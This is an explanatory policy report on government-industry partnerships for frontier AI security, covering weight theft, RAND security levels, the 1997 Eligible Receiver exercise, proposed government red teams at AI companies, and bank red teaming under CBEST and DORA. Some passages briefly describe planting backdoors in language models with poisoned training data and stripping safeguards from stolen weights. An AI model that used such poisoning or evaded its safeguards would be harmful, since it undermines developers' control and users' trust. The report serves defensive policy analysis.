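# Public-private partnerships for frontier AI security, and what red-teaming and cyber-defence programmes teach about them

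## What these partnerships are and the security problem they address

A public-private partnership is a standing arrangement in which a government and companies pool authority, staff, money, information or facilities for a shared aim. In computer security, the aim is usually to test important systems, share warnings about attackers, or fix weaknesses before someone exploits them. Governments have worked this way with banks, software makers and defence contractors for decades. Since 2023, the American and British governments have built similar arrangements with the companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Two public bodies do much of the work. CAISSI is the US government's AI testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and CAISI until autumn 2026. The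 UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's testing and research body. Both do pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders evaluate a model before its public release.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses "public-private partnership" for a much bigger project, in which the United States, its allies and the large technology companies would build frontier AI together, along the lines of the F-35 fighter programme. In a security partnership, the companies still build the models themselves, and the government helps to protect or test them.

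### Three tasks under one name

"AI security" is a loose term. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda drawn up with more than 20 experts from government, industry and civil society, applies it to almost everything at the intersection of cybersecurity and AI. That includes at least three jobs that need different people and produce different results.

One aim of these partnerships is to protect AI companies' own systems. A thief would mainly want a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that together encode what the model can do. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US non-profit research organisation RAND (2024), explains why they are attractive. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per 750 words. Someone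 who steals the weights therefore avoids nearly all of the expense. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and can remove the model's safeguards with fairly little further training.

Security has to cover more than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the techniques behind the models, some of which an employee can reveal in a short conversation. An intruder may also want to alter a model without stealing it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents in the training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger. The method worked in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

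Another job is testing what a model can help an attacker do. The attacker may be an ordinary paying customer, so even perfect protection of the company's network would not help. Testers try to measure how much more that person could do with the model than with just a search engine and existing hacking tools.

Other partnerships use AI to defend other people's systems, such as hospitals, power grids or the open-source software that much of the internet runs on. In these, the AI company is a supplier. Its model reads code, looks for flaws and proposes repairs, which someone else has to install.

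The jobs do affect one another. A model that is very good at finding software flaws is useful to defenders, dangerous in the hands of the wrong customer and more valuable to steal. But a partnership can do well at one job and contribute nothing to the others. For example, a government that has tested a company's model may know very little about the company's security.

### Red teaming a network and red teaming a model

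A red team is a group authorised to attack a system as a real adversary would, so that the owner can find and fix its weaknesses. A commercial red team is a private firm paid to do this by the company being tested, a regulator or a government. People in AI use "red teaming" both for attacks on a company's networks and for tests of a model, which causes a lot of confusion.

In a test of a network, the team receives a goal, such as copying the weights, and a list of permitted methods. For a serious exercise, Gekker and colleagues would permit malicious code, deception of employees, attempts to breach the building's physical security, and real or simulated human spying. If the team succeeds, it can report the steps it took, such as sending an email that fooled an employee and using that employee's password to open a server. Someone is responsible for each step and can fix the weakness, and the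 team can return later to test whether the fix works.

Testers can measure a model's abilities without breaking into the developer's systems. They give the model tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, writing code that exploits the flaw, or working through a simulated office network. They may also try to get around its refusals. The developer usually can't patch an ability that the tests reveal. It can add filters, train the model to refuse, restrict who may use it, or delay the release, but the skill generally stays in the weights.

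The two kinds of test draw on different expertise, and Banerjee and Aarne propose dividing the work accordingly in the United States. Teams from the intelligence agencies would attack AI companies' infrastructure, and private machine-learning security firms would try to poison the models.

### How strong an attacker?

Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it, so RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of operation a system at each level should withstand. The resources in the table come from RAND's definitions, as reproduced by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

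| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Hobbyist | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored group or intelligence agency | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
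| SL5 | One of the most capable states, on a top priority | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

An insider at SL3 has far less money than the syndicate but starts with access to the building and the files. At SL4 and SL5 the budgets understate the threat, because the attacker already has hacking infrastructure, legal cover at home and the power to intercept communications. The SL5 attacker also has skills years ahead of anything public. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 SL4-level operations a year, but only a handful at SL5.

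Each higher security level demands much more of the defender. RAND's benchmark for SL3 includes two independent layers of security, a programme against insider threats and attacks by an elite external red team with access to the company's designs and code. SL4 needs four layers, along with hardware that limits how fast data can leave. SL5 needs eight layers and, for weights not in everyday use, a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND says such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations, a weaker claim than the "likely" it uses for SL3 and SL4. In 2024 it judged SL5 impossible to achieve with the means then available. RAND's later design, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, suggests how much less convenient such security would make operations, since it relies on purpose-built facilities, one-way data links, fixed software and limited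 connectivity.

These benchmarks are based on expert judgement. The roughly thirty experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a state's best effort.

Gekker and colleagues estimated in July 2026 that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with their own money. SL5 would take at least five years, until 2031 at the earliest, and would need active support from national security agencies. They don't explain how they reached these figures, which are best read as the opinion of well-placed people. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, similarly said that even gaining the option of securing some weights against states could take years, because it is hard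 to protect a model that large numbers of untrusted people are using. It called for the National Security Agency and the US testing centre to take the initiative. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposed a national "sprint" towards SL5.

### Why companies would stop short

AI companies have a strong incentive to protect what they spent hundreds of millions of dollars on, so the economic argument for partnership is about the last and most expensive layers of protection. Gekker and colleagues argue that each extra layer costs more than the one before, and that a growing share of its benefit goes to people who are not paying for it.

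Suppose, for illustration, that a new safeguard costs $50 million and lowers the chance of theft by five percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $500 million, the safeguard is worth only $25 million to the company, which would sensibly decline to buy it. If the same theft would also do $2 billion of damage to everyone else, the safeguard is worth $125 million in all and should be bought. The government can change the company's calculation by sharing the cost, by promising to buy from firms that reach a given level of security, or by setting the same minimum for all firms, so that none loses ground to a less careful rival.

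The argument is sound, but it applies more to some aspects of security, and to some companies, than to others. Banerjee and Aarne point out that market incentives already protect availability well, because an outage costs revenue the same day. They think integrity, the assurance that nobody has tampered with a model, gets the least attention. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) expects government and business buyers to be more cautious than consumers, who often cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one. A company that sells mainly to banks will therefore hear about security from its customers, but a company that keeps its best model for internal use will have no customers asking about that model's security.

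Companies also need governments for work that no subsidy would let them do themselves. Only a state can run counterintelligence against another state's spies, operate sites with classified protections or negotiate with foreign governments.

### What a partnership can supply

Gekker and colleagues, some of whom work for a firm that sells red teaming to AI companies, distinguish five kinds of partnership.

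- **Infrastructure:** secure computing facilities, perhaps data centres built to military specifications. The authors see the Department of Energy and its national laboratories as the natural place to start.
- **Knowledge-sharing:** government specialists attack the company's defences, using methods that private testers would struggle to reproduce.
- **Research:** long-term work, for instance on cryptography, that no single firm has much reason to fund.
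- **Regulatory:** security standards, with incentives or legal duties to meet them.
- **Financial:** grants or subsidies towards the cost of protection.

The scheme focuses on protecting AI companies. It has no obvious place for a government laboratory that measures a model's hacking skill, or for a company that lends its model to the maintainers of public software, although both arrangements are partnerships in the ordinary sense and are relevant to security.

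A RAND study of US government partnerships by Kotila and colleagues, which the same paper cites as forthcoming, identifies what makes such arrangements work: shared objectives, complementary abilities, shared costs and risks, flexible agreements, jointly decided governance, and incentives such as protection of intellectual property or relief from some regulation. The contracts often last more than twenty years. A frontier AI company may replace its best model several times in one year, and a change of president can bring a new policy, so twenty-year commitments look like the hardest of these features to copy.

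Gekker and colleagues doubt that the older model will transfer to frontier AI. In their historical cases, the government was the main developer of the technology and could set security requirements from the start. With frontier AI, a few private companies hold the critical capabilities, the threats change as the models improve, and each company may fear that spending on security will help its competitors. These differences are a good reason to be careful with lessons from weapons programmes. They matter less for lessons from banks, chemical plants and hospitals, where private owners had built the systems long before officials asked to inspect them.

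Voluntary cooperation may also be limited in what it can achieve. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, then compared four options for AI. They rated legally binding standards highest for security but also most burdensome for industry. They rated voluntary collaboration lowest for security, because it helps only in selected areas and only with firms that choose to take part. They still thought it could be useful, for example by giving AI companies access to government vetting of their staff and to government penetration testing, which searches for flaws that an intruder could exploit. The other three options existed only as proposals, so their ratings are forecasts.

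### Legal forms and borrowed staff

The loosest legal form is a voluntary agreement, in which an agency and a company write down what they intend to do and either can withdraw. Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a US federal laboratory and a company do joint research. The laboratory may contribute people, equipment and facilities but may not pay the company, and the two can withhold the results from public-records requests for up to five years. Under a contract, the buyer specifies the work, pays for it and can enforce delivery, so a contracted red team has an incentive to please the buyer.

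Skilled people are often scarcer than money, and governments have several ways to borrow them. A detail is the temporary loan of a government employee to another agency. It is reimbursable if the borrower repays the salary and non-reimbursable if the lender bears it. A lender that bears the salary has a standing reason to call its expert home. A secondment is a temporary loan of staff between organisations, including between companies and government, in which the home employer keeps the employment contract. An engineer on secondment from a software company to a security agency still answers to the company in the long run, so the two employers have to settle what the engineer may see and take back. An agency can also turn to a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC), which a university, non-profit body or company runs for a sponsoring agency. Tight limits on outside work are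 meant to keep the centre free of conflicts of interest.

### Five questions

Partnerships with similar names can differ in almost everything that matters, and five questions help tell them apart. The first is whether the government has the authority to require a test or delay a release, or needs the company's consent at every step. The second is who supplies the staff, and whether they are permanent employees, people on loan or a commercial red team. The third is who pays, since the payer usually decides how long a test lasts and what is off limits. The fourth is who sees the results, because a company that keeps a finding to itself can fix its own systems but leaves others unwarned. The fifth is what changed as a result. Counts of meetings held or flaws reported are easy to find, but evidence that someone fixed the flaws, or held back a model because of a test, is much rarer.

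## Eligible Receiver 97 and the proposal for government red teams at AI companies

In June 1997 a red team from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, broke into the Defense Department's networks during an exercise called Eligible Receiver 97. Banerjee and Aarne use the exercise as the model for a programme in which government teams would attack AI companies. The precedent supports only part of their case, because the team attacked the networks of the department that ordered the exercise and only simulated attacks on civilian infrastructure.

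### The exercise

The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officer, directed the Eligible Receiver exercises, which tested how the Defense Department plans for and handles a crisis. The 1997 exercise ran from 9 to 13 June, without advance notice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's declassified slides, *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, describe it as the first large-scale test of the response to an attack on American information systems.

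*Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) reports that the red team played hostile forces from North Korea, Iran and Cuba that wanted to force a change in US policy. Navy Captain Michael Sare led the team, and Keith Abernethy was its chief targeting officer. They used publicly available tools and off-the-shelf equipment. Lieutenant General Kenneth Minihan, the NSA's director, told a Senate hearing that they had also relied on open sources and stayed within the law (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *Cyber Attack*, 1998). In a written statement, *Vulnerabilities of the National Information Infrastructure* (1998), Minihan said the exercise showed that a moderately sophisticated adversary could do considerable damage "with fewer than thirty people and a nominal amount of money". Those figures probably reflect the team's own size and cost.

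In the scenario, the attackers first targeted power and telephone systems, including the 911 emergency service, in several American cities. The team did not carry out these attacks but based them on an assessment of real weaknesses. The Joint Chiefs' list of participants contains only government bodies.

The attack on the military was real, and its targets were the National Military Command Center, four major commands and the Defense Logistics Agency. The team got into many computers, changed and removed data, and interrupted email and telephone service. The exercise also had a physical side, which Martelle reconstructed from documents released two decades later. Role-players hijacked a ship at sea, and the script included attacks on two satellite tracking stations, in Guam and Hawaii. One of the attacks involved hostages.

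Abernethy later said that the defenders were "on the run by the third day", although the red team had used only about 30% of what it could have. Abernethy is hardly neutral, but the Joint Chiefs also concluded that the department could barely detect an attack, let alone identify the attacker. It had no structure for coordinating its own defence and no means of working with the rest of the government, allies or private companies. Major General Byron of the Marine Corps reported that it was hard to tell a crime from an attack directed by an enemy, and therefore hard to decide whether the police or the military should respond. Most of these problems were organisational, so software patches would not fix them.

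### What changed afterwards

The technical follow-up was quick. The Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, a heavily redacted briefing from the weeks after the exercise, indicates that the NSA had already given about 80% of its list of weaknesses to the Defense Information Systems Agency, which supports the department's networks. The NSA expected to compile the rest by 1 August, and technical briefings or assistance visits were scheduled for all six targets between 23 June and 3 July. This is good evidence that the findings reached people who could act on them, though it doesn't show how many of the weaknesses they repaired.

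Organisational change took longer. In February 1998, while the United States was considering military operations in the Gulf, intruders broke into Defense Department computers through a well-known software flaw. Officials worried that a hostile state was preparing a larger attack, but the intruders turned out to be two 16-year-olds in California, perhaps with a foreign mentor. The Joint Chiefs concluded that the incident, code-named Solar Sunrise, confirmed the exercise's findings. Eight months after the exercise, the legal questions were still open and the department still had no effective warning system.

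Officials had known for some time that the networks were weak. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told the same Senate hearing that a defence organisation had attacked the department's systems 38,000 times in 1995 as a test. It succeeded 65% of the time, and 63% of the attacks went unnoticed. The 1997 exercise seems to have demonstrated this weakness in a way that senior commanders could not ignore, because it disrupted their own headquarters.

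In December 1998 the department set up the Joint Task Force–Computer Network Defense, its first joint cyber command. The National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense 20 Years Later* (2019) attributes the task force to both the exercise and Solar Sunrise. It also describes the earlier bargaining, in which the Navy resisted giving the task force automatic authority over the systems of any force at a raised level of cyber alert and objected to a draft charter that gave both top posts to Air Force officers. The services disagreed even though they answered to a single Secretary of Defense, so rival AI companies are unlikely to find it easier to agree on who takes charge in an emergency.

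### Did it lead to Cyber Command?

Martelle writes that the exercise "led directly" to what eventually became US Cyber Command, the military's command for operations in cyberspace. Banerjee and Aarne, citing Martelle, write that its findings "directly catalyzed" that development. Cyber Command does descend organisationally from the 1998 task force, which took on network attack as well as defence around the end of 1999 and passed to US Strategic Command in 2002. Two years later, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld split it into defensive and offensive units, which merged as Cyber Command in May 2010.

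But that was thirteen years after the exercise, and other events help to explain each step. Lopez (2020), in the official account *Commander Discusses a Decade of DOD Cyber Power*, points to a 2008 intrusion into classified and unclassified military networks. Robert Gates, then Defense Secretary, treated it as a warning and ordered the new command the following year. Warner's account of the command's origins, in *US Cyber Command's First Decade*, doesn't mention Eligible Receiver. It includes a 1995 RAND war game, a series of real intrusions discovered in 1998, and a view that took hold in the early 2000s that the military had to run and defend its networks as it would a weapon. Modest successes by the two later units then helped to persuade Gates to combine them. U.S. Cyber Command's own account, *Our History*, does mention the 1997 exercise, as one of several influences.

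The evidence supports the smaller claim that the exercise, reinforced by a real attack, helped to produce a coordinating body within about eighteen months. Cyber Command grew out of that body, but the 2008 intrusion might well have led to something similar anyway. Participants have also helped shape the public record. Sare filed the request that released many of the documents, and General John Campbell, the task force's first commander, obtained a redacted copy of the official video.

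The smaller claim is still encouraging for anyone planning a programme today. It is also a warning, because the department needed a real break-in to complete the work the red team had started.

### Two teams for one attack

Banerjee and Aarne want the government to fund regular exercises, organised by the Department of Homeland Security, the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. They worry mainly that an attacker will tamper with a model, which they argue typically takes two steps. The attacker first gets into the developer's systems, from outside or with an insider's help, and then interferes with training so that the model performs badly or serves the attacker's interests.

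Few people are good at both network intrusion and machine-learning security. Conventional red teams usually know little about machine learning, and specialists in machine-learning security may never have worked the way a foreign intelligence service does. The proposal therefore divides the work between intelligence-community teams, which would try to reach the training data, computing clusters and development systems, and private firms such as Gray Swan AI, Palisade Research or Trail of Bits, which would start from an assumed level of access to the model.

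The firms would work on replicas, because an attack on a real training run could ruin the model and waste millions of dollars of computing. Each replica would have isolated computers, a copy of the training process and representative versions of the model. In the first rounds, the attackers would have full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time. Later rounds would remove these advantages step by step, to find the minimum defences the company's staff would need to detect and stop an attack.

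Banerjee and Aarne say they are not confident that a replica is realistic enough. They are also unsure how to test data poisoning in the early, most expensive stage of training, because later training may remove the effect. If the effect remained, the developer might have to restart training.

Splitting the work solves a staffing problem but creates a gap between the two tests. If the specialists corrupt a model using access that no real intruder could have obtained, their success is weak evidence about the company's security. Their failure is falsely reassuring if a real intruder could get more access than they assumed. One remedy would be to run the network exercise first and include at least one round in which the specialists have only the access that the first team gained. This would require the government to share a sensitive finding with a private firm.

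The programme would start with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three more in its second year. By the third year, participation could become mandatory for frontier developers that the government has designated as critical infrastructure or whose federal contracts exceed a certain value, which the proposal does not specify. The results would be classified to keep them from helping attackers, and all participants would receive anonymised lessons.

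Experts seem to like the general idea. Those consulted for a study by Gekker and colleagues ranked detailed specifications for top-tier red teaming second among AI security projects for cost-effectiveness, and they ranked public-private partnerships sixth for importance. Irregular, the red-teaming firm that employs some of the authors, helped design the study and could profit from both recommendations. The authors disclose this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias.

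### Would it work at a company?

The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs could order a red team to attack military networks without warning the people who ran them, but a government red team would need an AI company's permission. The exercise could still surprise the company's security staff if the chief executive agreed to it without telling them. A bigger problem is that the company could negotiate the scope and may exclude the systems it is most worried about. Making participation a condition of federal contracts would give the government more leverage, but only over companies that want the contracts enough to agree.

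A test on live systems can also do damage. Weeks after the 1997 exercise, the Defense Department reported in a briefing that "restoration of systems continues". The department chose to run that risk with its own networks, but a company would be accepting it on behalf of customers and shareholders. Banerjee and Aarne propose using replicas to protect the training process, but only for the machine-learning attacks. A replica of the whole company would be a poor test of the network, since many break-ins depend on the habits of real employees. The government and the company would have to agree in advance which systems are off limits, who can stop the exercise and who pays if something breaks.

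Trust may be the hardest problem. The NSA both defends networks and breaks into them. Buchanan's *Nobody But Us* explains that these missions conflict because allies and adversaries use much of the same software. A flaw that the NSA could use against a foreign government may also be present in an American company's systems, and reporting it to the company could lead to a fix everywhere. The company may therefore wonder whether the red team will report everything it finds, and the agency has a reason not to use its best methods on the company's systems.

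Alan Paller, a prominent security trainer, raised this worry in 2009, when the Pentagon announced Cyber Command, which is often presented as the great success of Eligible Receiver. Paller praised the plan but warned, in Route Fifty's *DOD establishes Cyber Command to assume defense of military cyberspace* (2009), that it might "so militarize" the NSA's defensive arm that its partnerships with industry would never reach their potential.

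Supporters of the proposal can reasonably reply that foreign intelligence services will attack the leading AI companies without their consent, and without telling them which weaknesses they found. Few private testers know as much as the NSA about how such services operate. A written agreement could oblige the team to disclose every weakness it uses, and the Department of Homeland Security could manage the programme so that the company deals with a civilian agency. These measures would reduce the distrust but not remove it, because the testers would still come from the intelligence agencies.

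The agreement would also have to specify what kind of attacker the team is imitating. The 1997 result was more convincing because a small team got in using only public tools. But if thirty people with public tools failed to get into a well-defended company, the company would learn very little about how it would fare against an SL5 attacker. To test that, the NSA would have to risk exposing some of its secret methods.

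Secrecy about the results can also make them harder to use. Classification did not stop the NSA from giving its list to the Defense Information Systems Agency within weeks, but both were part of the same department. Engineers at an AI company may not have security clearances, yet they would need to know what to repair. Anonymising the lessons would be difficult with only one or two companies in the pilot, since others in the industry could guess where a finding came from. Excessive secrecy can also last a long time. More than twenty years after the exercise, Sare was surprised that the government had still not fully declassified it, and Abernethy complained that "politics and agendas" had blocked most efforts to use it as a public case study.

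### What the government has put in place

The NSA's AI Security Center is already an obvious home for the agency's half of such a programme. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, Congress gave the centre a statutory basis in the fiscal 2025 defence act. Section 6601 of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) directs the centre to develop guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states.

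Guidance lets the NSA share some of what it knows about foreign attackers without touching a company's network, which avoids most of the problems of consent and damage. But guidance cannot show whether a particular company's defences work. Neither can the NSA's separate role in benchmarking models under Executive Order 14409, because a benchmark measures what a model can do rather than the company's security.

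Two other sections of the act deal with the AI that the Defense Department buys and uses. Section 1512 gave the department 180 days from 18 December 2025 to write a cybersecurity policy for its AI systems, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The section also required a report to Congress by 31 August 2026. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* lists what Congress wanted to know, including current practices, gaps, commercial security products and any extra powers or money the department needs.

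Section 1513 matters more to AI companies. It orders the department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, then write it into its procurement rules. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that the rules would bind contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. The advocacy group ARI, which lobbied for the section, says the framework will cover tampering, theft, supply chains, risks from staff and incident reporting. The department must also weigh costs against benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), and ARI notes that it must consider the risk of slowing progress.

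Section 1513 is the closest of the three provisions to the third year of Banerjee and Aarne's proposal, since both use federal contracts to create a duty. But section 1513 requires contractors to meet a standard, whereas the proposal would require them to let a government team try to break in. The section's framework covers AI that the Pentagon acquires, so a company's most capable model may fall outside it while the company keeps that model for internal use.

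## Commercial red teams testing banks under CBEST

Under CBEST, a scheme launched in 2014, a public regulator decides which British banks must face a red team, and private companies carry out the attack. Vigilance Security Magazine's *Bank of England works with CREST to deliver cyber security framework* described it at its launch as the first scheme of its kind led by a central bank. Insurers, asset managers and the companies that run payment and clearing systems take the same test.

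The Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's arm for supervising banks and insurers, runs CBEST with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to the Bank's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the regulators may request a test in the ordinary course of supervision or after an incident, or a bank may propose one and get their agreement. A request is in effect a requirement, since the scheme's table of responsibilities leaves the decision to the regulator alone.

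### One test, step by step

A test takes 9 to 12 months on average, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*. It begins with a letter to the bank, which then has 40 working days to contact its supervisors. The bank then forms a control group of a few senior people at the top of its chain for reporting security incidents. Nobody else at the bank knows about the test, and the regulator must approve anyone who joins the group. Because these people are at the top of the chain, an alarm raised by the bank's defenders reaches someone who knows the intrusion is an exercise.

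The regulator and the control group then agree on the scope. The regulator names the services whose failure could harm customers or the financial system. The control group proposes the computer systems behind each service and explains its choice. Together they decide what the attackers should try to do to each system, such as steal data, alter it or stop the service.

The bank then hires and pays two firms, one for intelligence and one for the attack. The contracts must include clauses drafted by the regulator, which require the bank to hand over, on request, every draft and final document the firms produce. The red team needs the bank's written permission, because without it the break-in could be a crime under the Computer Misuse Act.

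The intelligence firm spends about ten weeks looking for anything an attacker could use, such as an exposed server or leaked internal documents, and studying which criminals, states or insiders might target the bank. The bank gives it some inside information to save time, since a real attacker might prepare for months and would not worry about the law. The firm then writes scenarios, each with an attacker, a goal and a method. If it discovers a serious weakness, it must tell the control group immediately. The bank can fix the weakness, and the red team can later act as if it were still there, so the warning doesn't spoil the test. At a three-hour workshop, the regulator comments on the intelligence reports and hears the red team's draft plan.

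Planning and carrying out the attack takes about 14 weeks. The red team works on the live systems that serve customers, unless there is a legal or ethical obstacle. It usually reports to the control group and the regulator every week. If it gets stuck, the control group can give it a "leg-up", such as a working account inside the network, so that it has time to test the inner defences. The regulator must agree to the help, and the red team must record it in its report. Some attacks may be ruled out, including physical ones and floods of traffic that knock a service offline. In a destructive scenario, the team can stop once it is able to do the damage.

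The red team generally has two weeks to deliver its draft report. It interviews the defenders, who by now know what happened, and grades how well they detected and handled the attack. All the parties then meet to review the results, and the red team says how much further it thinks it would have got with more time and money. The test has no pass mark. The bank writes a repair plan, the regulator asks for changes, and supervisors track the repairs for six to twelve months or longer.

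The regulator sees the scope, the scenarios, the attack plan, the results and the repair plan. Before sharing these documents, the bank removes staff names, server names and similar technical details, which would help attackers break in if a report were stolen. It may not edit its detection and response grades. Banks outside the test see only an anonymised annual review.

### Why one firm studies the attackers and another attacks

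Under CBEST, the red team has to work from scenarios that another firm has based on evidence about real attackers. If it chose its own, it might favour the methods it knows best or those most likely to produce an impressive report. The Bank of England uses the term "golden thread" for this link between a threat against an important service and the test itself. The link also helps the control group persuade the board to pay for repairs after the test, because an attack that criminals have already used on other banks is harder to dismiss than one the testers invented.

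The red team and the intelligence firm do not work entirely separately. The red team comments on the draft scenarios to make sure it can carry them out, and the intelligence firm stays on during the attack to supply new information. The Bank's guide describes two independent companies but does not expressly forbid one company from doing both jobs.

Both firms must be accredited by the Bank of England and belong to CREST, a security industry body with an enforceable code of conduct. CREST also examines individuals, and accredited firms must employ people who hold its certificates. *CBEST Red Teaming*, a web page by the accredited firm Pen Test Partners, gives the minimum experience for the two senior attack roles as 14,000 hours of penetration testing (about seven years of full-time work), including or alongside 4,000 hours at financial institutions.

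### From CBEST to European law

The European Central Bank (ECB) published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in May 2018, which authorities could choose whether to adopt. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied since 17 January 2025, made this kind of testing compulsory for the financial firms that authorities select. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), DORA and its technical standards set out what a test must achieve, and TIBER-EU, which is not binding, explains how to run one.

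Article 26 of DORA, the European Union's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires a threat-led penetration test on live production systems at least every three years. The authority can shorten or lengthen the interval for a particular firm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), in force since July 2025, sets out the details and by default covers the banks that matter most to the financial system, central clearing houses and securities depositories, the largest exchanges and insurers, and payment companies that handle more than €150 billion a year. An authority can exempt a firm whose size or risk does not justify the test.

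The attack must last at least 12 weeks and use at least three scenarios. One scenario may be based on an imagined future threat instead of the intelligence. Within ten weeks of the end, attackers and defenders replay the exercise together, move by move. The repair plan must then give each weakness's root cause, the people responsible for fixing it and the risk of leaving it alone.

The EU rules are specific about who may do the work.

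| | Intelligence provider | External red team | Bank's own red team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum team | Manager with 5 years' experience, one other person with 2 | Manager with 5 years' experience, two testers with 2 each | A lead and two others, all employed by the bank or its group's technology company for the past 12 months |
| Earlier assignments, team combined | 3 | 5 | No fixed number |
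| References from earlier work | 3 | 5 | None |
| Authority's role | Can block the contract | Can block the contract | Must approve their use |

The European Union's Article 27, *Requirements for testers for the carrying out of TLPT* (2022), also requires testers to have insurance against their own misconduct and negligence. They must hold a certificate from an accreditation body in a member state or follow a formal code of conduct. That is looser than the British rule, which requires accreditation specifically for CBEST. The EU also lets one company supply both the intelligence and the attack if the intelligence staff are separate from the testers and don't report to them.

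CBEST relies on outside firms, but DORA allows some banks to use their own staff. The authority must first check that the bank has enough people for the job and has dealt with conflicts of interest. The threat intelligence must come from an outside provider, and the exercise must not weaken the bank's everyday defences. Every third test needs an external team, and a team that mixes internal and external testers counts as internal. The biggest banks, which the ECB supervises directly, may only use external testers.

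Test managers at the European Central Bank (ECB) watch each exercise. If a bank does not correct a breach of the rules, the ECB can end the test and order a new one. It can also refuse the attestation that other countries' authorities accept as proof of a valid test.

### What thirteen tests found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests, in which red teams used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. The review gives no count of failed attempts, so the total doesn't show how often tactics succeeded. The tactics it covers include steps as basic as collecting employees' names from public sources.

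Most of the weaknesses that red teams found were ordinary. They included unpatched computers, weak passwords and passwords that staff had saved in spreadsheets or open folders. Some accounts had far more access than their owners needed. Some help desks did little or nothing to check who was calling, and poorly adjusted alarms missed the early stages of an attack. Once inside, the teams could often move between networks because the banks had not properly separated them. Some banks had not even properly separated their development systems from their live ones. The scenarios commonly imitated capable states and organised criminals, but much of what worked would also have worked for a less capable attacker.

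The banks' assessments of their own threat intelligence were much more positive. Their scores beat the target in all four areas, and most rated their day-to-day intelligence work as their strongest. The two results are compatible, because a bank can be good at gathering intelligence and still miss an intruder. But a regulator with only the self-assessment scores would have had a very incomplete picture.

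The same kinds of weakness recur. In 2024 the Bank was already using the results of earlier tests to stress the importance of basic security. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* quotes the regulators as saying that the next year's findings "continue to highlight gaps in firms' foundational cyber defenses". That doesn't prove that tested banks fail to fix their weaknesses. The regulators choose the participants afresh each cycle and publish no names, so the 2025 group may have included banks that had not been tested for years. Comparing two successive tests of the same bank would provide the best evidence, but only the supervisors can do that.

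A consultant in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* draws a different lesson, calling CBEST tests "limited point in time assessments" that should supplement a bank's own continuous testing. This seems right, because a bank's own staff could search for passwords stored in a spreadsheet at a much lower cost than hiring an elite red team.

### Cost, scarce testers and the choice of tester

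The expense is hard to avoid because each test occupies two specialist firms and some of the bank's most senior staff for most of a year. Regulators limit the total mainly by testing few firms. In the EU, companies in one group that share computer systems can take a joint test, and several banks can share a test of a supplier they all use. A bank that operates in several countries can run a single test for all its regulators. STAR-FS is a companion scheme from 2024 for the rest of the British financial sector. The regulators and CREST jointly wrote the Bank of England's *STAR-FS Implementation Guide* (2024).

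The shortage of testers is harder to solve because DORA has increased demand across the EU. AFME's *DORA draft RTS on TLPT*, the banking trade body's response to the draft standards, warned that outside testers might not be available and argued for using experts whom banks already employ. AFME's members would gain from looser rules, but the final text suggests that the Commission shared some of the concern. In exceptional circumstances, a bank may hire testers who don't meet the requirements if it deals with the extra risk and the authority does not object. This helps keep tests on schedule, but with some loss of quality.

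The bank also chooses and pays the testers who report on its failings, and testers who hope for repeat business have a reason to understate them. CBEST deals with this mainly by involving the regulator throughout. Officials help set the scope, hear the weekly updates and can demand the drafts, so a softened final report would be easy to spot. The Bank of England also requires the testers to tell the regulator if they suspect that the bank has left weak systems out of scope, tipped off its defenders or pressed for a more favourable report. The bank being tested must report any manipulation by the testers to CREST.

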